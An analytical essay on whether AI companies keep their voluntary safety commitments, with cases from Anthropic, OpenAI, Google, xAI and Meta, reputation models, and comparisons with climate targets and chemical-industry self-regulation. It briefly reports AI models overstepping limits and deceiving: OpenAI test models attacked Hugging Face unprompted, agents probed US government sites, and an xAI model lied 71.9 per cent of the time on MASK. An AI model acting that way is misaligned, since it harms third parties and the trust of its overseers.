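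A company could break a promise to pause without acting in bad faith. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model cared only about the public and still abandoned its plans when the time came to carry them out. Anthropic may sincerely believe that the world is safer if it stays at the frontier. If so, a pause would mean giving up the good it expects to do there, and the promise would be harder to keep because its leaders could feel a duty to break it. Outsiders therefore have reason to doubt that safety promises will last, even when they come from idealistic companies.

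### Pausing without a promise

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of its alignment work. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if necessary. It also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

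This would have surprised some close observers. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had interpreted the share filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. Six weeks is also a considerable sacrifice if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give something up for safety in the autumn of 2026. It also counts against the idea that the company dropped its pause commitment because it never wanted to wait. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a company willing to wait six weeks might not be willing to wait six months. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, and Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not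 be built safely, "we would stop". The 2023 policy had a lower threshold for stopping, since it required the company to stop if its safeguards were merely late.

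## The record of other AI safety promises

Anthropic published every version of its policy, so its record is fairly easy to follow. Other companies made their promises in government announcements, blog posts and terms of use, and often didn't say what would count as keeping them. They kept some of these promises, kept some late, broke a few, and rewrote others to avoid breaking them. Quite a few promises can't be tested because nobody outside the company can find out what it did.

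### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised research on risks to society and on problems such as cancer and climate change.

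The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it would not have applied to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

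The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A company can score low without having broken its word. The companies promised to protect their weights, for example, but they didn't promise to publish how. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but its company scores only fit the lower figure.) Some of the eleven may have had excellent security and a good reason not to describe it. Others, as Wang and colleagues note, largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

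High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images, so they passed without doing anything. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which is similar to advertising them. OpenAI, the top scorer, got no point for reporting its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

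It is also unclear how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance, so most of these promises remain untestable.

### A deadline in Seoul

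One of the promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easy to check. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Nine of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so this part of the pledge took them no effort. Naver published one later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline made them do it.

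xAI had only a draft. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) put off choosing its tests and limits to a future version. For a test of practical virology, the limit was "X%", with 15 per cent as an example. The company promised an updated version within three months but took about six.

METR's December 2025 survey of twelve companies does not include six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Some of the six were not building the most capable models, so the omission may have mattered little. But Z.ai and Mistral were prominent enough for the Future of Life Institute to grade, and it found that neither had a framework by June 2026.

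The Seoul signatories also made a much harder promise. In the extreme, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. No company has publicly said that it reached this point. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can also change them. The pledge allowed for changes of approach but required companies to explain them publicly. Of the four frameworks compared earlier, only Meta's repeats that requirement.

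### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. In the same announcement, it invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team, so it began to benefit from the promise at once.

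Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to its 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

OpenAI probably broke this promise, though the four years don't end until July 2027 and other teams' work might count towards the total. OpenAI gave no figures when it dissolved the team, so outsiders can't calculate that total.

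The promise should have become easier to keep with time. It referred to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI could have kept its promise late without giving up much of its computing power. The difficulty was presumably that computing power was scarce in the first year, when researchers working on new products wanted it too.

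### When a company says the promise did not apply

When companies seem to have broken a promise, they often say that it didn't cover the model in question, and they rarely admit that keeping it was too expensive.

xAI's case is the clearest. The full framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025 set a limit on dishonesty. The company would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, the public test of lying under pressure. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave the new model's dishonesty rate as 71.9 per cent, and xAI released it anyway.

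xAI's reason was that the model was meant for writing code, not for use as a general assistant. But the framework made no exception for coding models. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for a watchdog called the Midas Project, points out that a model that acts on its own, as coding models do, arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, also concluded that xAI had violated its policy.

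The breach may not have been very dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. But xAI ignored its own limit within a week, when it could have written in an exception for coding models a few days earlier, and that gives some reason to doubt its other promises. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 per cent of the time, which just met the limit. xAI deleted the limit in June 2026.

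xAI deserves some credit for publishing the score that exposed it. It had been less open in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) noted that xAI had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about its risk assessments. It published its first model card, a short report on a model's abilities and tests, about six weeks after the release.

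Under the White House commitments, companies were to publish reports on all significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and within days anyone with a free account could use it. The model card appeared about three weeks later and gave few details. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. The White House text gives no deadline, so the card was late only by the ordinary expectation that a safety report comes before public use. But calling the release "experimental" did nothing to protect the people who could already use the model.

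Google's next dispute was about what counts as a new model. Its safety framework called for fresh evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done more tests, which had shown the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. Google kept its promise if it did the tests before the launch, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

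OpenAI's dispute in the same month was over the wording of its framework. It classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, a level at which the framework seemed to require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability, so under its interpretation the requirement depended on something it couldn't reliably measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

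Some of these explanations may be sincere, and a rule written for chatbots may fit a coding tool badly. But it is suspicious when a company notices the mismatch only after the rule has become inconvenient.

### Bans on military work

Several companies once restricted military uses of their AI. In 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses, and Meta's terms for its open models included a similar ban.

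OpenAI deleted those words in January 2024, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It said it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The Future of Life Institute finds that between 2024 and 2026, all three companies and Anthropic went from banning military applications to seeking defence partnerships.

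These promises count as "rewritten". Google had said in 2018 that its list of bans might change as it gained experience, and people can reasonably disagree about whether armed forces should do without AI. But the companies justified the change by citing rivals and national security, and none said that AI weapons had turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared. The bans had also become more expensive to keep. Google had made its promise mainly to calm its own employees, but in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

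Anthropic later provided one of the better examples of a company giving up money to keep a promise, though a narrower one. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

It is harder to know whether the military respects such limits. A company can sincerely promise to prevent certain uses and still be unable to see whether they happen. When reporters asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said that he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

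### OpenAI pauses work on Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to protect Critical models during development. No model was near that level at the time, so the promise required no sacrifice until August 2026, when keeping it began to require a substantial one.

A month earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI found out a week later and responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Astra, the model that would later test the framework, had played no part in the attack.

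On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing well. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

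OpenAI began taking precautions when it only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level, more than three weeks before it reached that conclusion on 1 September. A company looking for an excuse to delay could have run more tests first.

The burden was real, though hard to measure. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. A spokesperson said that Astra's release was some weeks late (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The slowdown came at a bad time for OpenAI. Investors were disappointed with its growth, according to Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion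 in a quarter, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was growing much faster.

OpenAI seems to have kept a promise when doing so was to its disadvantage, but the evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI decided which work had to stop and when it could resume, and some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. It had never written down what the Critical level required, so it also chose the standard it then met. Liu reports that some online commenters wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a convenient excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would have difficulty telling such an excuse from a real safety pause.

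It is also unclear how much the framework contributed to the August pause. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had strong reasons to slow down even without a promise, because a second attack would have been a disaster for it. The July pause shows that it was willing to stop when its own rules did not require it to. It paused again in late September, after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The framework probably made the August pause faster and broader, but OpenAI had other reasons to pause.

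### What the cases have in common

| Promised | Promise | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 2018** | Google will not build AI for weapons | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 | Rewritten |
| **July 2023** | White House signatories will describe their models' capabilities | All sixteen did | Kept |
| **July 2023** | White House signatories will protect model weights | Eleven of sixteen published no evidence by the end of 2024 | Untestable |
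| **July 2023** | Google will report on significant new models | Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card came three weeks after release | Late |
| **July 2023** | OpenAI will give 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment research | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, reportedly far short of this | Probably broken |
| **By 2024** | OpenAI and Meta will not allow military uses | Both loosened their bans in 2024 | Rewritten |
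| **May 2024** | Seoul signatories will publish a framework by February 2025 | Nine of the original sixteen did; xAI finished six months late | Mostly kept |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI will apply safeguards at the High level | OpenAI and its critics disagree about GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI will protect Critical models during development | OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026 | Kept, as far as outsiders can tell |
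| **August 2025** | xAI will not release a model that lies half the time or more | It released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time | Broken, later rewritten |
| **By 2026** | Google will re-evaluate models after major updates | Google says it tested Deep Think | Untestable |

Companies mostly kept their promises to publish something, which usually takes a few people a few weeks. These promises are worth having because critics can hold a company to a published framework. But keeping them is weak evidence of what a company will do when keeping its word means delaying a product or turning down a customer.

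Precise wording didn't guarantee that a company would keep its promise. The Seoul deadline and xAI's limit were both easy to check. Most companies met the deadline, but xAI broke its limit almost immediately. The precise wording made that breach hard to deny, whereas nobody can say with the same confidence whether Google properly protected its weights.

Only a few of these promises have required a large sacrifice, and the results are mixed. OpenAI seems to have kept one by accepting a delay for Astra and broken another by not giving its alignment team the computing power it had promised. The two tests were more than two years apart, and by the second, OpenAI's own models had attacked another business. This is too little evidence to support a general rule about which companies keep their word.

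### How far to trust the scorecards

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI got a C in the results table but a C+ in the text, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

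The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels. For Anthropic and Meta, anyone can confirm this by comparing the old and new texts. The finding is less clear for OpenAI, which added an escape clause about careless rivals in 2025 but kept the duty to halt development at the Critical level. The reviewers' evidence also ended two months before the best example of a company keeping such a pledge, OpenAI's pause in work on Astra.

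The grades involve a lot of judgement. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The reviewers relied mainly on public information, which makes it hard to tell a careless company from a secretive one. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, and the institute says it can't verify what companies tell it.

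The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its serious concerns about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Mistral objects that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

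None of this makes the finding about pause pledges wrong, because it rests on documents that the companies published. Even a reviewer who opposed pauses could see that Meta had changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The letter grades deserve more caution because they depend on what the reviewers consider an adequate safety programme.

Every such record is also skewed by what gets noticed, because a broken promise is more likely to make news than one quietly kept. Suppose companies keep 50 of 100 promises, and the press reports 90% of the broken ones but only 10% of the kept ones. Readers will then hear about 45 broken promises and 5 kept ones, and may conclude that companies almost never keep their word. Watchdogs can add to this skew. The Midas Project's tracker, for example, looks for changes and violations.

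The record is also biased towards kept promises, because companies announce their own good deeds, as OpenAI did with its pauses, and some breaches never come to light. If OpenAI's alignment researchers had stayed and said nothing, the company might now appear to be keeping its 20 per cent promise. Wang and colleagues avoided part of the problem by checking every signatory against a complete list of promises, whether or not anyone had complained.

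## When reputation makes a company keep its word

A company that breaks a safety promise may lose the trust of the people it promised. In the basic model, that trust was worth 12 to the company, too little to make it accept a delay that would lower its payoff by 30. We can derive the 12 from the yearly value of being believed and how much the company cares about later years.

### What future trust is worth

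Suppose that being believed is worth *b* a year to the company, because good researchers join it, cautious customers buy from it and regulators leave it alone. If it breaks its word now, nobody believes it again, so it loses *b* next year and every year after that. A gain a year away is worth a fraction δ of the same gain today, so the total loss is

*b*δ + *b*δ² + *b*δ³ + … = *b*δ/(1 − δ).

Leaving aside any fine, the company keeps its word if waiting costs no more than this:

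*L* ≤ *b*δ/(1 − δ).

With *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 12, so the company would break its promise if the delay cost 30. It would wait only if δ were at least 0.91, or if being believed were worth at least 7.5 a year.

A δ of 0.91 is plausible. A company would have it if it wanted a return of 10 per cent a year and was certain to stay in business for ever. But δ must also reflect the chance that trust will soon stop mattering. If a company would value a certain gain next year at 0.95 of the same gain today, but sees a one in three chance that within the year some developer will get so far ahead that nobody else's reputation counts for much, its δ is about 0.63. Future trust is then worth about 5 instead of 12.

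Expecting one decisive race therefore weakens the influence of reputation. It probably also makes waiting more harmful to a company, which may never catch up if it falls behind. A company that is running out of money also has a low δ, as does a chief executive who plans to leave in two years, even if the company has a long future.

The formula overstates the effect of reputation in two ways. First, it treats the damage to the company's reputation as permanent. If people forgave the company after two years, the loss would be only about 4.3. Second, it includes only one costly delay. If every year brought a one in five chance of another late safeguard, a company with a δ of 0.8 would keep its word only when each delay cost less than about 6.7. If each delay cost 30, the company would expect to spend 6 a year to protect a reputation worth 3 a year, so even a very patient company would break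 its word.

### Profits that a cheat would lose

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied firms that sell goods whose quality customers can't judge before they buy. They assumed that no court would enforce a promise of quality, that managers placed no value on honesty for its own sake, and that a cheated customer would immediately warn all the others.

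Klein and Leffler showed that these warnings aren't enough to keep firms honest. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, an honest firm earns no profit on its future sales, so it loses nothing when its customers leave.

For example, suppose a good product costs 8 to make and a shoddy one that looks the same costs 5. At a price of 8, an honest firm earns nothing, and a cheat makes 3 per customer before its customers leave. At a price of 8.30, an honest firm earns 0.30 a year per customer. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, those future profits are worth 3 today, so cheating no longer pays. Klein and Leffler compare the extra 0.30 to protection money that customers pay for honest treatment.

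These profits attract new firms, which can't win customers by charging less, because customers assume that a cheap product is shoddy. So the firms compete by spending on things that would be worthless if their customers left, such as expensive signs, advertising, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, because a customer who sees it can infer that the firm expects years of good profits and would be foolish to lose them by selling shoddy goods.

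An AI company's reputation for safety may be an asset of this kind. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading developers, and it would presumably lose more from a scandal than a company that never made that claim. Klein and Leffler also found that growing firms need a smaller profit margin to stay honest, because more of their sales lie in the future. AI companies' sales are growing quickly, which is encouraging, but a price war would reduce the profits that give them a reason to be honest.

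Reputation fails completely if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, for the same reason that it fails for a durable-goods seller whose market will eventually close. But Klein and Leffler point out that reputation can still work if customers know only that the firm will close one day, and not when. A decisive race in AI would probably only weaken reputation, since nobody knows when the race would end.

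A bigger weakness of the comparison with ordinary goods is that Klein and Leffler's customers find out when they have bought something shoddy, while an AI developer's customers may not. A business that buys a coding assistant gets the same assistant whether or not the developer protects the model's weights from theft. The business may never learn that the security was poor, and it loses nothing unless a thief later harms it. Reputation therefore protects a developer's customers better than it protects other people a thief might harm.

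### A clear breach, and someone to punish it

Reputation can make a company keep its word only if breaches are clear and people who can punish the company notice them. If people notice only half of all breaches, and only half of the company's supporters react to those, the expected loss in the example falls from 12 to 3.

xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's published limit on lying was a clear breach. OpenAI's dispute with its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex was less clear, since people first had to agree on what the framework meant. When a company amends a promise before the promise binds, it technically commits no breach at all. Its audience has to decide whether to treat the amendment as one.

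It takes effort to notice that a company has broken its word, and the company's audience changes over time. Klein and Leffler observe that if customers forget about cheating, or if new customers keep arriving who haven't heard about it, firms gain more by cheating and need a larger profit margin to stay honest. Many people who use an AI product today had probably never heard of its developer in 2023, let alone read what it promised then.

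To punish a company for breaking its word, people must have something it wants and be willing to withhold it, even though they often lose something too. A researcher who resigns gives up a salary and interesting work. A customer who leaves needs a product of similar quality from a more careful developer, which gets harder to find as more developers weaken their promises. A company is therefore less likely to be punished for dropping a safeguard once its rivals have dropped it, and if all the leading companies did so, customers would have no good way to punish any of them.

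### How four audiences have reacted

As Rosenstock points out, workers, competitors, consumers and regulators may each interpret the same signal from a company differently. Their reactions to weakened AI promises in 2025 and 2026 are hard to measure, and the timing of events is weak evidence of what caused them. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported on 16 February that safety researchers had just quit OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight days later, Anthropic published the policy that withdrew its pause commitment. If the researchers had left a week after that change, many people would have taken their departure as a protest against it.

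Staff have reacted the most visibly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his view that the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He wrote that they "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. But he objected to the race as a whole, and the article does not connect his resignation to any change in Anthropic's policy. In 2024 Jan Leike came closer to alleging a broken promise when he complained that OpenAI had left his team short of computing power.

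A resignation can also inform people who would not otherwise have noticed a problem. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's posts, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Some colleagues who stayed at Anthropic were just as blunt. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Staff can evidently embarrass a company, but it is much less clear that they can change what it does. Two months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model, but it gave better security and alignment work as the main reasons, and it might have done the same without Coxon.

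Customers don't seem to have deserted the companies that weakened their promises. In the summer of 2026, a few months after Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, its sales were growing much faster than OpenAI's. Withdrawing the commitment may have lost it some sales, but the effect must have been small compared with that of demand for better models. Anthropic even lost a contract with the Pentagon, a very large customer, by keeping a restriction.

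Investors' reactions are harder to see. Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, so neither had a daily share price to move when it changed a policy. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but their advertising businesses are so large that a revised safety framework would probably have too small an effect on their share prices to detect. Investors may also welcome a weaker promise. Those who were disappointed with OpenAI in August 2026 wanted faster growth, which a promise to pause makes harder.

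Governments have mixed motives too. In September 2026 the White House accepted new voluntary commitments from six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which had all weakened earlier promises that year. Officials may have decided they needed more from these companies, or they may not have held the changes against them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google one of its large AI contracts, five months after the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The old pledge might well have ruled out some of the work the Pentagon wanted.

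A company that is thinking of weakening a promise today therefore has little evidence that doing so hurt its rivals. Reputation may still have an effect, because some companies may have kept a promise for fear of the reaction, and outsiders would never hear about the amendments they decided against. These possibilities are hard to tell apart with only about a dozen developers to study, but other industries offer much larger samples.

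### Climate targets that disappeared

Many companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, published in *Nature Climate Change*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

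| Outcome | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about it | Companies with media coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Met** | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| **Missed** | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| **Disappeared** | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it without having met it. Finnair's 2020 target, for example, was missing from the airline's financial statements when 2020 arrived. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

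Some companies dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one, not to hide a failure. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome of some disappeared targets from companies' reported emissions, and 63 per cent of those would have been missed. If the same were true of all 320 disappeared targets, about 290 companies in total would have missed their targets, more than three times the number that reported doing so. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 per cent happened in 2020.

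Companies that missed their targets generally suffered no measurable penalty. Jiang and colleagues found no significant share price reaction in the three days around the release of the results. They also found no increase in shareholder proposals on the environment or in hostile media coverage. Environmental ratings were generally no lower, although one rating agency marked down companies that had missed easy targets. The researchers checked whether investors had already known about the failures, or had forgiven them because the targets were ambitious, but neither explained the lack of a penalty.

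When companies first announced their targets, however, their environmental ratings and media coverage improved. In the basic model's terms, announcing a target brought a benefit and missing it brought almost no penalty. Companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that some of them had seen that failure went unpunished and never meant to reach their targets. Targets are still common, and *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

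Kraft Heinz and FedEx may be exceptions. Both missed their targets, and the failures made headlines. Over roughly the next two weeks, their shares did 5.8 and 4.2 per cent worse than expected, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the headlines caused any of this. All three companies whose failures reached the news had admitted them in their own reports. Among the companies that missed their targets and whose reports Jiang and colleagues found, two-thirds had not. If journalists rely on these admissions, their coverage will mostly punish companies that are honest about failing.

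Three-fifths of the companies nevertheless reported meeting their targets. They may have wanted to save energy anyway, cared about the climate, or chosen goals they were already close to reaching. Success was most common in industries with relatively low emissions, such as health care and finance, and least common in materials and energy. This suggests that companies more often keep promises that cost little to keep, although Jiang and colleagues found that ambitious targets were no more likely to fail than modest ones.

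AI companies would find it harder to drop a promise quietly than companies with emissions targets do. Only about a dozen have safety frameworks, and critics compare the versions line by line. This scrutiny may help, since companies whose emissions received more media attention met their targets more often and dropped them less often. But it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the remaining risk from an AI model is "acceptable" than to tell from the figures whether a company has cut its emissions by a fifth.

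### A joint promise by chemical companies

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent a decade earlier. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so even a careful company suffered from the mistakes of careless ones.

The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. They promised to follow more than 100 management practices for preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and dealing with the public. But one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association never expelled anyone for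 falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used figures that factories must report to the US government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

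Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were *more* likely to be members. This makes sense if membership works as insurance, because a company with a poor record has the most to gain from looking like everyone else. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". Because heavier polluters were more likely to be members, a simple comparison with other firms would be unfair to the programme, so they looked at how quickly each group improved.

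Members improved no faster than other firms, and in one analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left in those years, so this stricter comparison had little data to draw on. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company that cited its own progress as proof that the programme worked would have been misleading people.

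Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and dealt better with the fact that firms choose whether to join. Their method relies partly on the other plants a firm owns. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a company that faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure may make the company more likely to join the programme, but it doesn't directly affect pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then changes, membership is a more plausible cause.

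They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. Members may have made less effort because membership reduced the pressure from neighbours and regulators. The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents, although estimates of how much better vary widely. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

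The trade association required outside certification from 2005, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents either.

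A similar programme in the American nuclear industry apparently worked much better. King and Lenox note that fewer companies took part and that they competed less with each other. The government regulator could also punish companies that fell short. Twice, the industry's own safety institute gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and judge compliance impartially.

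### What carries over to AI

AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. Many people who hear that an AI model has broken into another company's computers will think worse of AI companies in general. A joint pledge can help a careless developer as Responsible Care helped heavy polluters, by listing the developer's name alongside those of careful ones. Like the chemical companies, AI developers mostly set their own targets and judge their own progress.

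AI companies are fewer and better known than the 1,500 chemical firms, so people can more easily blame the right one. Their leading researchers are also scarce. A chemical company could probably replace an unhappy engineer easily, but an AI company would struggle to replace a whole team of safety researchers who left for a rival. Those researchers therefore have more power than most employees to enforce a promise, as long as they have a more careful employer to join.

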